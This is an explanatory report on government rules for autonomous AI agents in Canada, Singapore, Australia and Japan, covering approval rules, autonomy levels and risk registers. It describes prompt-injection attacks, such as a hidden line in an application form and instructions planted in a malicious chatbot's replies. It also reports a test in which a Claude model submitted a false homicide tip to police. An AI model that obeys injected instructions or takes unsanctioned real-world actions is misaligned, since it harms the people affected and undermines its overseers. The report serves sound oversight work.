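# Government rules for using autonomous AI agents in public administration

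## What AI agents do in government and why they have their own rules

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out actions through tools such as databases, email or payment systems. Government departments have used computers to issue payments and letters for decades, and more recently their staff have used chatbots to draft text. An agent combines elements of both, because it works out the steps of a task and then carries them out in live systems. Between October 2025 and October 2026, authorities in Australia, Canada, Japan and Singapore published documents specifically about AI agents.

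Most of the uses that governments describe are clerical. The Treasury Board Secretariat, which oversees Canada's federal administration, lists jobs such as checking that an application is complete, retrieving the applicant's file and passing doubtful cases to an official in the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence*. The Digital Transformation Agency (2026), which advises the Australian government on digital policies and standards, suggests gathering data for compliance reviews. Japan is giving agents to ordinary staff. *政府職員18万人の生成AI「源内」、AIエージェント環境の提供を開始 安全ルール「源内基準」を公表* (春夏冬, 2026) reported that on 20 October 2026 the country's Digital Agency began to roll out an agent service on Gennai, an AI platform for about 180,000 government employees. A more powerful Gennai tool, which the agency aims to introduce by about December 2026, can carry out dozens or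 hundreds of steps in sequence, including running commands and fetching web pages.

### How an agent works

The Digital Transformation Agency describes an agent's operation as a cycle of perceiving, reasoning and acting. The software takes in data from sources it has permission to use, compares the data with its goal and limits, and calls a tool to take an action. The result becomes new input, and the cycle starts again.

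An official might give an agent this instruction, taken from the Canadian guide: "Schedule a meeting with Marc, Lisa, and Darren next week." The agent reads the three calendars (perceiving). It finds that everyone is free at one time on Tuesday and another on Thursday, and picks Thursday because no room is available on Tuesday (reasoning). It books the room and sends the invitations (acting). If Lisa declines, the agent takes her reply as new input and looks for another slot. It continues until everyone accepts, or until it reaches a limit and asks the official what to do. The official does not have to tell it to check the rooms or how to handle a refusal.

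The language model in an AI agent produces only text. Ordinary software around the model runs some of that text as commands and feeds the results back to it. The agent can therefore do only what that software has permission to do, whatever commands the model writes.

An agentic system is one or more agents and the tools, permissions, memory and coordinating software they use. In a large system, one agent may break a goal into steps, another may carry them out, and a supervising agent may pause the work until it is approved. The coordinating software, called the orchestration layer, assigns these tasks, connects the agents to tools and tracks their work.

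Official definitions differ on how many agents a system needs to count as "agentic". *Governing with agentic AI* (OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government, 2026) uses the term for systems of several coordinated agents. The guide from Canada's Treasury Board Secretariat includes single agents in its main text but requires several in its glossary. A definition that includes single agents is more useful for rule-making, since one agent with access to a payment system can do a lot of damage.

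### Agents, chatbots and fixed-rule automation

Fixed-rule automation, such as a script that routes invoices, follows steps that a programmer wrote in advance. A chatbot composes text in reply to a request and leaves a person to decide what to do with it. Digital NSW's *AI agent usage and deployment guidance* (2025), from the digital office of the Australian state of New South Wales, compares both with agents along these lines:

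| | Fixed-rule automation | Chatbot | AI agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What starts it | A schedule or an event in a workflow | A person's request | A person's request, or an event such as a change in data |
| Who sets the steps | A programmer, in advance | A person, request by request | The agent, within limits that people set |
| The person's part | Designs the rules and reviews exceptions | Accepts or edits each result | Sets the goal and watches for anomalies |
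| Typical failure | Stops working when the rules change | Gives a wrong answer that nobody checks | Takes a wrong action or runs up costs |
| Example | Routing invoices | Drafting emails to customers | Taking in a complaint, sorting it and opening a case |

Digital NSW also treats learning from experience as a characteristic of an agent, which seems too strong. Under the Digital Transformation Agency's definition, an agent may learn from feedback "when permitted". This better fits products that keep notes between tasks while the underlying model stays the same.

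The categories are also hard to separate in practice. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology notes in *AI Insights* (2026) that software vendors are adding agent features to everyday office products, and that staff with no technical training can set up an automated process by describing it in plain language. A department can therefore acquire agents without deciding to buy them.

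The rules depend most on when a department can check what a system does. It can test a fixed-rule system before launch because the steps are already written, and it can read a chatbot's draft before anyone relies on it. An agent's steps do not exist until the task begins, and some may take effect before anyone checks them.

### State-changing actions and the three kinds of oversight

A state-changing action alters a record, sends a message, spends money or otherwise changes something outside the agent. Sending someone a calendar invitation is a state-changing action, but reading their calendar is not. The Canadian guide's examples are sending, publishing, approving, spending and updating records. Some actions are harder to classify. A web search retrieves information, but the query may also send a claimant's name to an outside company.

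The Digital Transformation Agency distinguishes three modes of human oversight, according to when a person steps in:

- With a human in the loop, a person must approve a specified action before the agent takes it. The agency's examples are payments, entitlements and mass notifications.
- With a human on the loop, the agent acts by itself while a person watches and can pause or override it.
- With a human out of the loop, the agent acts by itself and people check samples or audit records afterwards.

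In the meeting example, the official might approve each invitation, watch the agent make bookings and stop it if necessary, or review a sample at the end of the month. One system can use all three modes. An agent in a benefits office could fetch files unattended, send routine reminders while a clerk watches, and wait for a signature before it pays anyone. An autonomy level is a grade for how much an agent may do without a person's approval. The Canadian guide lists four levels for the meeting task, from suggesting times to rescheduling when people's availability changes.

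Official wording is not always this exact. The British department insists that agents make no critical decisions "without human expert insight". That could mean that an expert must approve each decision, or only that an expert must help design the process, in which case an agency could comply without involving a person in individual decisions.

### Why acting in official systems is different

A public body needs legal authority for much of what it does. A letter refusing a licence or stopping a benefit can change the recipient's legal position, and only an official or body with the power to make that decision may do so. Because software holds no office, a department that lets an AI agent send such a letter has to show whose power the agent used and whether the law allowed that person to leave the step to a machine.

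デジタル社会推進会議幹事会's *行政の進化と革新のための生成AIの調達・利活用に係るガイドライン* (2026), the Japanese government's guideline on buying and using generative AI, includes a worked example of software that answers routine incoming email. The software counts as high risk if it sends replies without an official's check, even though an error in this kind of work would not do serious harm.

Agents also make personal records harder to protect. A chatbot with no connection to other systems works from what staff paste into it, whereas an agent fetches material itself. If its account has access to too many files, it can retrieve or disclose information irrelevant to the task. The Digital Transformation Agency also warns that agents may keep more data in memory than they need, and that this data can then leak from one task into another.

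Some mistakes an agent makes are harder to undo than a poor draft, which an official can delete. A stranger who has read a medical file can't be made to forget it, and recovering money that a claimant has already spent on rent causes hardship. Speed makes this worse, because an agent with access to a mailing list or a bulk-update function can repeat a small error thousands of times before anyone notices.

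Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* that administrative law in most democracies also requires officials to give reasons for consequential decisions to the people affected. They add that an identifiable person must be answerable for a public act. A log of an agent's actions helps with both duties but does not fulfil them. It may show that the agent opened a file at 10:04 and changed the claim's status at 10:05, but the claimant needs to know which rule the department applied and which facts it relied on.

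Prompt injection is a weakness that agents share with chatbots, but it is more dangerous in software that can act. It occurs when instructions hidden in material an agent reads cause it to depart from its task. Language models process their instructions and the material they read as one run of text, and they do not reliably distinguish the two. For example, someone could add a line in white type to an application form telling the agent to mark the form as verified. A chatbot that followed this instruction would write a misleading summary, while an agent might update the record. Government offices are exposed because much of their work consists of reading documents that the public sends in.

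Fixed-rule systems have long changed records and sent out decisions, and they too can be opaque and unfair. Rystrøm and colleagues note that a program may contain thousands of intersecting rules, too many for anyone to keep in mind. In their example, a rule that refuses benefits after six months without work looks neutral but may discriminate against women on maternity leave. Existing law on automated decisions already covers many of the issues that agents raise. Digital NSW lists a dozen statutes and directions that bear on agencies' use of AI, on privacy, public records, discrimination and other matters. But such general laws seldom specify which tools an agent may use, who approves a payment halfway through a task or how staff stop a run that has gone wrong. The newer documents mostly try to address these questions.

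### Which documents bind whom

A statute is a law passed by a legislature. It binds government agencies, and courts can enforce it.

A binding directive is an order to departments from within the executive, such as from a cabinet, treasury board or central ministry, often issued under a statutory power. Officials must comply, though a citizen usually cannot sue on the directive alone. The Government of Prince Edward Island's *Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is an internal policy of this type from a small Canadian province. It is based on the Financial Administration Act, and the provincial Treasury Board Secretariat administers it with the government's IT service. Australia's federal policy on responsible use of AI sets mandatory requirements for accountable officials and transparency statements, according to a departmental notice archived in ANU Cybernetics' *Digital Transformation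 Agency*.

A technical standard specifies how to design, build or test a system. Digital agencies and standards bodies write these standards, which are compulsory only where a statute, directive or contract requires them.

Many offices issue voluntary guidance. Canada's Chief Information Officer issued the *Guide on Departmental AI Responsibilities* under a section of a federal policy, but the functions in it are "recommended". Security services also publish guidance. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security produced *Joint guidance on the careful adoption of agentic artificial intelligence services* with agencies from Australia, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States.

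A document's title does not reliably show whether it is binding. Japan's generative AI "guideline" is labelled "Normative", so ministries must comply with it. It ranks below a 2025 statute on AI and a plan that the cabinet adopted in December 2025. Its June 2026 revision brings agents under the government's general oversight of AI but sets no specific measures for them. A separate guideline supports voluntary efforts by businesses. Australia's agent document is an addendum to a technical "standard", but its content is guidance.

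The main documents written specifically for agents are these. None is a statute.

- October 2025, New South Wales: Digital NSW calls its guidance "a guideline only" and not mandatory.
- January 2026, revised May 2026, Singapore: the Infocomm Media Development Authority's framework for agentic AI is voluntary.
- 22 May 2026, Canada: the Government of Canada guide is guidance, and binding duties come from other instruments, such as the Directive on Automated Decision-Making where it applies.
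- 4 June 2026, Australia: the Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum to the AI technical standard for Australian Government* is best-practice guidance that agencies using agents are "expected to apply".
- 20 October 2026, Japan: the Digital Agency's Gennai standard is an internal rule with duties for the officials who use, administer or develop that one platform.

Governments can take five broad approaches, and some combine them. Canada's guide for agents relies on narrowly limiting an agent's authority and having a person approve its consequential actions. Singapore's approach first lists what an agent can do, then attaches controls to each capability. Australia and Japan assign duties to particular people at every stage, from design to retirement. Canada's directive on automated decisions, like rules in the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States, ties an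 agency's duties to how a decision affects the person concerned. The most permissive approach lets agents complete whole services while officials check the results.

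## Limit the agent's authority and approve its consequential actions (Canada)

Under the Canadian approach, a department decides in advance which data an agent may read, which tools it may call and which actions it may take. A public servant then confirms most of the actions that change something. The Government of Canada guide recommends agents mainly for "tightly scoped internal workflows" in which officials make the final decisions. The Treasury Board Secretariat advises departments to consider an agent only if they have defined the outcomes they want, the limits on its decisions and the person accountable for it. They must also be able to test and monitor its risks for as long as it runs.

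### Four levels of autonomy

The guide uses the task of scheduling a meeting to illustrate four levels:

| Level | What the software does | What the person does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Assistive | Suggests times | Chooses a time and sends the invitations |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Proposes a time and drafts the invitation | Approves the invitation |
| 3. High autonomy | Schedules the meeting, logs its actions and notifies the user | Gives a general instruction and delegates the permissions |
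| 4. Adaptive autonomy | Watches for changes in availability, proposes or makes new bookings within set limits, and escalates exceptions | Sets the limits and deals with the exceptions |

The guide does not set separate controls for each level, so a department that places its agent at level 3 still has to work out what testing, logging and approval it needs. The Secretariat notes only that opportunity and risk both grow with autonomy. Its controls depend mostly on what an agent can do, which makes sense because an agent that books rooms and one that pays invoices could both be at level 3.

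### Bounded autonomy

The Secretariat adds two principles for agents to its existing ones for generative AI. The first, bounded autonomy, is meant to prevent unsafe actions by keeping an agent within tight, explicit limits on its data, tools, permissions and scope.

The most important safeguard is to give the agent read-only access by default. The agent can view material and write drafts, but the department lets it send, update or publish only for the step that needs it. For example, an agent that checks grant applications could read a file and draft a request for a missing document, but could not send anything.

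Each agent should also carry a label such as "draft only" and a short, plain-language list of what it can and cannot do, which staff see whenever they use it. It should be obvious to staff whether the agent is suggesting an action or taking one.

Every agent gets a unique identifier, so that staff can trace its actions. Without one, an agent working through an official's account could leave her name on changes she never made. Rate limits cap how often an agent can act, and data limits restrict what it can access, use or share. A cap of 20 emails an hour would give staff time to notice that an agent was writing to the wrong people before it had written to thousands.

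The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026) is stricter, recommending that organisations never grant agents broad or unrestricted access and use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Read literally, this would probably rule out some uses the Secretariat suggests, such as retrieving applicants' files. Canada's national AI safety institute has also published guidance on keeping agents from causing harm beyond their intended tasks, according to the University of Toronto's *U of T and Vector researchers develop guidance on AI agent containment*.

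### Recoverability

The second principle, recoverability, deals with mistakes that are not prevented. Staff should be able to redirect, pause or stop an agent easily and return it to a safe state. Under the Government of Canada guide, designers should assume that someone may eventually compromise the agent, its tools or its credentials.

For this reason, the agent's logs should be kept in a system that the agent cannot change. They should show which tool the agent used, when it used it, the type of input and the result. Staff record the actual values only when oversight, security or program integrity requires it. A log might therefore show that an agent changed an address at 10:05 but not what the old address was. To reverse the change, the department would need to keep earlier versions of the record elsewhere.

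The stop switch also has to be outside the agent, because an agent that is stuck in a loop or following an attacker's instructions may not respond to a request to stop. Staff can still cut off its access. The Secretariat suggests that managers measure how long it takes to pause an agent, how long it takes to fix a fault and how many cases the fault affects.

For actions that cannot be fully undone, the guide recommends previews and human approval beforehand, and corrections afterwards, such as withdrawing a message or notifying the people affected. It also calls for legal reviews to identify work that a department should not give to an agent because nobody could reverse the result.

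### The approval rule

When an agent's action changes a system's state, the design should include a review or confirmation step "unless the expected impact is demonstrably low and the action is trivially reversible". Three actions by an imaginary agent in a business licensing office show how these two conditions work.

- The agent tags an application as incomplete in an internal queue. A clerk can remove the tag with one click, and if it only changes the icon that staff see, the impact is low. The agent can act without approval. If tagged files wait an extra three weeks, the impact is no longer low and a person should confirm the tag.
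- The agent emails an applicant to ask for a missing document. This is unlikely to do much harm, but nobody can make the applicant unread the message. A person should confirm it.
- The agent suspends a restaurant's licence because the record shows an unpaid fee. A clerk can restore the licence in seconds, but the restaurant may already have closed for the evening and lost the income. A person should confirm this too.

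The guide's own meeting example is harder to classify. At level 3, the agent sends invitations without approval. It can cancel an invitation, but people may already have seen it. If cancelling counts as reversing the action, a follow-up email might also make the document request "reversible". If it doesn't, most level 3 scheduling would need approval and so become level 2. The glossary doesn't resolve this, because its definition of reversibility is broad enough to include corrective steps when a full undo is impossible. The guide also doesn't specify who must show that an impact is low, or what evidence they need.

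Québec has written a more specific rule. The Ministère de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique's *Guide sur l’utilisation responsable de l’intelligence artificielle agentique* (2026), which lists the federal guide among its sources, makes human supervision mandatory when an agent does any of the following:

- changes official data or triggers an action in a system
- communicates with a third party
- commits the organisation to spending money
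- uses personal or confidential information
- handles an ambiguous, complex or disputed case
- makes a recommendation that affects a person or organisation.

The ministry allows review after the fact only for internal, reversible, low-impact actions, so the email to the applicant would not qualify. Actions with significant effects need approval in advance. The list also includes recommendations, which the federal approval rule does not cover. An agent that ranks applications changes no records, but its ranking may determine who gets a grant if officials follow it.

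The Québec ministry also sets conditions for supervision. The reviewer needs enough information to understand a proposed action, and the power to change, refuse or escalate it. If supervision is unrealistic, the organisation should not use an agent for the job.

### Departing owners, sub-agents and tired reviewers

Both documents assume that someone is responsible for each agent. In the Government of Canada guide, the designated owner remains accountable even when the agent acts alone within its approved permissions, and a named delegate covers absences. When the owner changes jobs or leaves, the department should pause, reassign or deactivate the agent unless it has explicitly transferred ownership. This applies to personal agents as well as those that serve a whole program. Otherwise, an official could set up an agent to email weekly reports and then move to another department, and the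 agent could keep sending them for months with access that nobody reviews.

Some agents create sub-agents to do parts of a task. The guide extends accountability to these sub-agents, but it does not specify who approves them or whether they may have permissions that the original agent lacks. Québec's guide bars an agent from widening its own permissions. An agent able to create a sub-agent with more access could get around this rule by passing the work to it, so a department would need to apply the same limit to both.

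People who approve hundreds of similar requests may stop reading them. The Secretariat asks departments to plan how much oversight an agent will need, who will provide it and how they will deal with reviewer fatigue. It doesn't set a maximum number of approvals per person or a minimum time per approval.

Staff may also come to rely on an agent more than its designers intended. The guide calls this "automation drift", a term that also covers an agent moving away from its approved purpose. For example, officials may at first use an agent's ranking of applications as one piece of information but, as their workload grows, end up approving whatever it ranks highest. Permissions and logs are unlikely to reveal this, because the agent has not exceeded its authority and a person has approved every case. The Secretariat recommends watching for over-reliance, making spot checks and occasionally having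 experts do the agent's tasks by hand. Comparing the experts' results with the agent's may show that the agent has become less accurate or that staff are out of practice.

### Two illustrative cases

The guide ends with two hypothetical case studies. In one, an agent drafts replies to service requests and sends cases to the right team. During a surge in requests, it also starts closing tickets, although its designers meant it only to write drafts. This happens because the ticketing system marks a case as resolved after certain reply or routing actions. Some clients get incomplete service, and staff have to reopen their cases.

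In the well-managed version, the agent cannot send final replies or change a ticket's status. If it triggers a closure, it pauses automatically and alerts the team. Staff have a stop button and a tested way to reopen tickets. When the surge comes, the agent still triggers closures, but staff quickly find and reopen the affected cases.

The first principle failed here, although the Secretariat presents the case as a success for its approach. An agent with no power to change a ticket's status still caused tickets to close, apparently because the ticketing system reacted to something the agent was allowed to do. The closures could be reversed, which prevented lasting harm. A department that copied this design would need to check the list of permissions and also test every permitted action for side effects.

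In the other case, which concerns prompt injection, an agent that scans documents obeys instructions hidden in one of them and exposes sensitive information. In the well-managed version, staff test the agent with misleading prompts before launch and remove links, scripts and macros from everything it reads. The agent has read-only access to approved sources, and external sharing is off by default. It can do little beyond adding a tag, creating an alert or sending a document for review.

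The staff also design the agent to ignore instructions in documents. This is probably the weakest safeguard, because models don't reliably ignore such instructions. If it fails, the limits on access still help, because a deceived agent could mislabel a document but could not easily send it outside the department.

### The case for narrow authority

The main advantage of limiting permissions is that a department can contain an agent's mistakes without predicting them. A written instruction works only if its author anticipated the problem and the model follows the instruction. Withholding access to the payment system prevents wrong payments even if nobody anticipated the problem and the model doesn't follow its instructions.

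An incident in July 2026 shows how written instructions can leave gaps. Anthropic was running an automated test in which its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invented and performed tasks on randomly selected web pages. On a page about an unsolved homicide, the model used a police form to submit a false tip, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Anthropic had barred the model from buying things, opening or logging in to accounts, giving personal data and making destructive submissions. It had not prohibited filling in and sending ordinary forms.

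The Philadelphia police reported that the tip had gone to spam and that nobody had passed it on for investigation. They also criticised a two-month delay in detecting and reporting it. With enforced read-only access, the model could have read the page but not submitted the form. An approval step would have given a person a chance to notice that the tip was invented.

Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations, as *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) also reported. This was a company's test, not a government service, and a single case is little evidence of how often such errors happen. But a government agent that can use web forms could make the same kind of mistake.

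Approval also suits how public authority works. When an official confirms a licence suspension before it takes effect, a person with legal power has at least had the opportunity to decide. An audit a month later may find a mistake, but only after the suspension has closed the business.

### The cost of approval

Checking an agent's work before approving it can use up the time the agent saves. Suppose an official takes six minutes to process an application, and an agent prepares the same case for her approval. If checking it properly takes her four minutes, she saves only two. She could save almost all six by approving it after ten seconds, but she would hardly have checked anything.

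Staffing plans could make it harder for people to approve agents' actions. *Feds to spend $1 billion on digital transformation of public service* (Pringle, 2026) reported that Canada's federal government would spend $1 billion on adopting AI while staying on course to cut the public service by 10 per cent by 2029. Departments may therefore have more agents and fewer people to oversee them.

The Secretariat replies that a department can start with a small task and close supervision, then give the agent more freedom as staff gain experience and confidence. The Government of Canada guide adds that consistent performance may lower the remaining risk, though monitoring must continue.

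This answers only part of the objection. A good record could help show that an agent's tags or file transfers have little impact and no longer need approval. But a letter still could not be recalled once sent, and a suspension could still cause harm, so under the current rule a person should keep confirming those actions however well the agent performs. Time savings would have to come mainly from gathering information, drafting and minor internal changes.

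The guide also does not specify how many successful cases justify wider permissions, or what error rate should reverse them. An agent's record is less informative after the department replaces the model behind it, because the new model may make different mistakes. The federal guide tells departments to reassess risks when an agent's tools, data sources, permissions or scope change, but does not mention a new model. The Ministère de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique lists a change of model as a reason for reassessment.

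## List what the agent can do and attach controls to each capability (Singapore)

Under Singapore's approach, a department first lists its agent's capabilities, meaning the types of action the agent can carry out on its own. The department then looks up the risks of each capability and adopts controls for the serious ones. For example, an agent that can only search the web may mislead the official who uses it, but one that can also send letters may mislead thousands of people in the government's name.

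The most detailed version of this method is GovTech Singapore's *Agentic Risk & Capability Framework*. According to the document, the Responsible AI team at GovTech, the government's technology agency, developed the framework with contributions from the digital ministry and the national cyber security agency. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) has written a broader guide for organisations of any kind.

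### Why capabilities and not tools

Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025), in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, argue against listing approved tools, such as particular search engines or database connectors, because tools and actions do not correspond one to one. Several search products let an agent do the same thing, while a single connector to GitHub, a site where programmers store code, lets it both read proposed changes and make its own. Rules for every product would soon be out of date and might treat equivalent products differently.

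Assessing agents by capability also lets a department give simple agents a lighter review. A manager without technical training can more easily judge whether an agent should make payments than whether it should have a particular connector.

Khoo and colleagues define official communication as publishing messages for an organisation "without human oversight". An agent whose letters all need a clerk's approval therefore lacks this capability, and the department leaves the associated risks out of its assessment. If the clerk approves letters without reading them, the public still faces much the same risks.

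### From capabilities to controls

The framework covers an agentic system's components, design and capabilities. The components are the language model, its tools, its instructions and its memory. The design covers how agents connect to each other, what each may access and how staff monitor them. Every system has these parts, so their risks form a baseline for all agents. Capabilities vary from one system to the next, and Khoo and colleagues sort 13 of them into three groups:

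| Group | Capabilities |
| --- | --- |
| Cognitive | Planning and managing goals; delegating to other agents; choosing tools |
| Interaction | Conversing with people; handling images, audio and video; sending official communications; making business transactions; searching the internet; operating a computer by mouse and keyboard; using other software interfaces |
| Operational | Running code; managing files and data; managing computer systems |

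A system can fail in three ways: the agent performs badly or pursues the wrong aim, an outsider manipulates it, or a tool or other resource malfunctions. The resulting harm falls under one or more of nine hazards. Four are security hazards: harm to data, applications, infrastructure and networks, or identity and access controls. The other five are safety hazards: crime, discriminatory or hateful content (including biased decisions), other inappropriate content, danger to users, and misrepresentation, which includes spreading false information.

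Each entry in the list of risks, called the risk register, combines a part of the system with a failure and a hazard. For example, an agent that manages files may work inefficiently and overload a database with repeated queries, which disrupts the applications that depend on it. Khoo and colleagues suggest keeping only risks that research or real cases support. This limits speculation, but a new kind of failure enters the register only after someone has documented it.

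GovTech Singapore's *Interactive Risk Register* contains 46 risks and 88 controls, which have three levels:

- Cardinal controls (level 0) are fundamental, and an organisation must adopt them as written. For an agent that searches the web, one is to use a structured search service instead of copying text from web pages.
- Standard controls (level 1) allow an organisation to adopt or sensibly adapt them. One is to filter web content before it enters the model's prompt, so that the model is less likely to treat it as instructions.
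- Best-practice controls (level 2) are recommendations for high-risk systems. One is to have a separate model extract the required fields from an input and discard everything else.

It is not always clear which controls are mandatory. GovTech Singapore describes cardinal controls as requirements that nobody can waive, but its *For AI Developers* recommends a "comply-or-explain" approach to technical controls, which would normally let a team depart from one if it gives a reason. The levels for human approval also overlap. Approval of high-impact actions is a standard control, but confirmation of high-impact or irreversible tool actions is cardinal. Since agents act through tools, a department could reasonably wonder whether it may adapt the approval step.

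### Two worked examples

Khoo and colleagues apply the method to a hypothetical agent called Researcher. It takes a question from a user, clarifies the scope, plans the work, searches the web and writes a report. Its three capabilities are planning, conversing and searching the internet. These capabilities and the baseline together give 38 applicable risks.

The team scores each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and from 1 to 5 for likelihood. The imaginary company that owns Researcher has set thresholds of 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, and a risk must reach both to count as relevant. Prompt injection through a malicious website stays on the list. It scores 4 and 5 because attackers have done it in several real cases and need no access to the company's systems. The team drops the risk of repeating personal information, which scores 2 and 3 because Researcher finds only information that is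 already public. Ten risks remain, and the register lists 17 controls for them.

The other example, Vibe Coder, builds web applications for people who cannot program. It writes and runs code, manages files and systems, and puts the finished application on a test server. It has seven capabilities and 48 applicable risks. Its company is more cautious and sets both thresholds at 3, which leaves 25 relevant risks. One is that the agent deletes files or database tables. This risk scores 4 for likelihood, and it scores 3 for impact because the application is only on a test server.

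About a quarter of Researcher's risks are relevant, compared with half of Vibe Coder's. Khoo and colleagues attribute Vibe Coder's longer list partly to its greater capabilities and partly to its lower threshold. Because the two examples differ in both, the totals alone cannot show how much the threshold matters.

The individual scores are more informative. Khoo and colleagues published 28 for Researcher, and GovTech Singapore published 35 for a real agent that its staff built to check factual claims. Applying different thresholds to those scores gives these results:

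| Minimum impact | Minimum likelihood | Researcher: risks kept out of 28 | Fact checker: risks kept out of 35 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 | 9 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| 3 | 2 | 11 | 10 |
| 2 | 2 | 15 | 14 |

Using Vibe Coder's thresholds for Researcher would have added nothing to the GovTech team's work. Lowering the likelihood threshold to 2 would make more difference, especially for the fact checker. It would add four risks, including the risk that poisoned or biased training data leads to misinformation or discriminatory decisions. The team scored that risk 3 for impact and 2 for likelihood, and dropped it because the threshold was 3 for both.

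The published totals for the two hypothetical agents are not reliable enough to serve as benchmarks. Vibe Coder is listed with 48 applicable risks, but the whole register contains only 46. The main text gives ten relevant risks for Researcher, but the detailed scores mark only nine as relevant. Only three of those nine match the reference numbers in the text, and two of the text's ten numbers do not exist in the register. Most likely, the register was revised and the examples were not updated. The steps still make sense, but a department should not expect its own agent to produce similar totals.

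### The model framework for organisations in general

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) is voluntary guidance for any organisation that builds or buys agents. Version 1.5, published on 20 May 2026 and updated on 5 June, incorporates feedback from more than 60 companies. The digital ministry's launch statement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), described the first version, released in January, as a guide for enterprises.

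GovInsider's *Five ways that GovTech Singapore is derisking AI development* reported that an internal policy called IM8 governs information technology across Singapore's public sector and sets controls according to each system's risk. GovTech has also released a government-wide standard on agents, with guidance for public officers on common threats and security practices.

IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space (the actions its tools and permissions allow) from its autonomy (its freedom to decide how to reach a goal). A department can reduce either one without changing the other. For example, it can require an agent with access to many systems to follow a fixed procedure, or let an agent decide how to investigate but only allow it to read files.

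The framework has four dimensions:

- Assess and bound the risks upfront. An organisation considers how much harm an agent could do and how likely it is to go wrong, and then limits its tools, data and freedom. Each agent gets its own identity, and users should not be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves.
- Make humans meaningfully accountable. The organisation divides responsibilities among its leaders, product teams, security staff, users and suppliers, and decides which actions need approval.
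- Implement technical controls and processes. Staff test the agent's whole sequence of steps as well as its final answer, release it gradually and monitor it in use. They also review significant changes, including a new version of the model.
- Enable end-user responsibility. Users learn what the agent can do, what data it uses and whom to contact if it malfunctions. Employees get enough training and practice to do essential work without it.

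Like Canada's guide, IMDA prefers enforcing limits in software to instructing the model to follow them. But it says a model can be the better safeguard where fixed rules work badly, such as when detecting harmful content.

### Human checkpoints

Continuous supervision of every agent is impractical at scale, in IMDA's view, so organisations should choose significant checkpoints at which a person must approve an action. It suggests four kinds:

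- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision in healthcare or law
- irreversible actions, such as deleting data permanently, sending communications or making payments
- unusual behaviour, such as opening a database unrelated to the agent's work
- actions that users have chosen to approve themselves, such as purchases above a certain amount.

IMDA classes communications as irreversible, which avoids the Canadian guide's ambiguity about whether a follow-up message can reverse an email. However, its checkpoints would probably allow more changes to internal records without approval than the Canadian rule would, because organisations could exempt changes that are moderately important but reversible.

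Dayos, a Singapore-based software company, divided its internal IT requests this way, based on how much harm a mistake would do, whether staff could undo it and whether a person could realistically review each step. An agent handles 60 per cent of requests, including password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30 per cent, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer approves it. The agent does not handle the remaining 10 per cent, which include security changes. A government department could use the same three criteria, but far fewer of its actions may be as easy to undo as a password reset.

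IMDA also advises organisations to keep approval requests short and make the risk clear. For a high-risk action, the organisation can require the reviewer to write down a reason. If no reviewer is available, the system should refuse the action by default. Organisations should track how often reviewers reject or change an agent's proposals and how quickly they respond. A low rejection rate may mean that reviewers are rubber-stamping proposals, or that the agent is usually right.

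### The public-sector case studies

Most of the framework's case studies come from companies, but three draw on work inside the Singapore government. In October 2025, GovTech gave its developers two coding agents, Windsurf and GitHub Copilot's agent mode, and added Claude Code in April 2026. At first it allowed the agents only on non-critical systems that held less data. It also blocked them from Model Context Protocol servers, which connect agents to outside tools and data.

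During this phase, GovTech set up central logging and a list of approved servers. As of the May 2026 version, it was beginning to extend the agents to developers in other agencies, with vendors and contractors to follow. It had also found that constant approval requests were a burden, so developers can now choose to run an agent in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer. Because the sandbox limits the damage an agent can do, the agent can carry out some commands there without asking.

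In a separate project, Google and three Singapore agencies tested agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and using a mouse and keyboard. One possible use was to help citizens apply for social assistance. The testers gave the agent both relevant and irrelevant personal details to see whether it would leave out the irrelevant ones. It included them in what IMDA calls "a significant number of cases". In its recorded reasoning, the agent sometimes treated the details as relevant, or treated everything it had received as required.

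Another possible use was to have an agent test the safety of chatbots. The testers built a malicious chatbot whose replies contained instructions, and the agent sometimes followed them and opened arbitrary web addresses. A list of permitted websites could have stopped this. IMDA does not give error rates for either test, so the tests show that these failures can happen but not how often.

The last case study concerns OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people direct through chat apps such as Telegram. IMDA drew on the experience of GovTech, the Cyber Security Agency and companies that had tried it. Because OpenClaw came with few security controls, IMDA advises against using it unmodified in critical systems or installing it on work devices that hold sensitive data. It recommends several agents with narrow roles instead of a single powerful one. Software outside the model should enforce human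 approval, since the model may fail to follow an approval rule that exists only in its instructions.

These cases support testing agents before use and releasing them gradually. They are weaker evidence about agents that deal with the public, because the only agents in regular use in these cases help programmers.

### The case for starting with capabilities

A department using this approach does not have to create a risk assessment from scratch for each agent. Before giving an existing agent web access, it can look up the two risks the register lists for that capability and consider their controls. When researchers discover a new attack, a central team can update the register once, and every later assessment will cover that attack. Developers also know what to expect before they start building.

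The approach suits governments with many small projects. Canada's approval rule covers when a department should involve a person, but it gives little guidance on which failures to test for when an agent only reads and summarises. The Singapore method produces a list of specific problems, such as relying on an unreliable website, even for Researcher, which changes no records and sends no letters.

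There is little evidence that this makes agents safer. Khoo and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has evaluated the framework empirically. In *ARCvisor*, Foo, Khoo and Lee (2025) describe a tool that uses language models to identify an agent's capabilities and score its risks, which users then check. In a small pilot within their organisation, participants rated the tool's accuracy at 4.4 out of 5, and all said it cut assessment time by more than half. The pilot did not track whether the assessed agents caused fewer incidents.

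### Who sets the threshold

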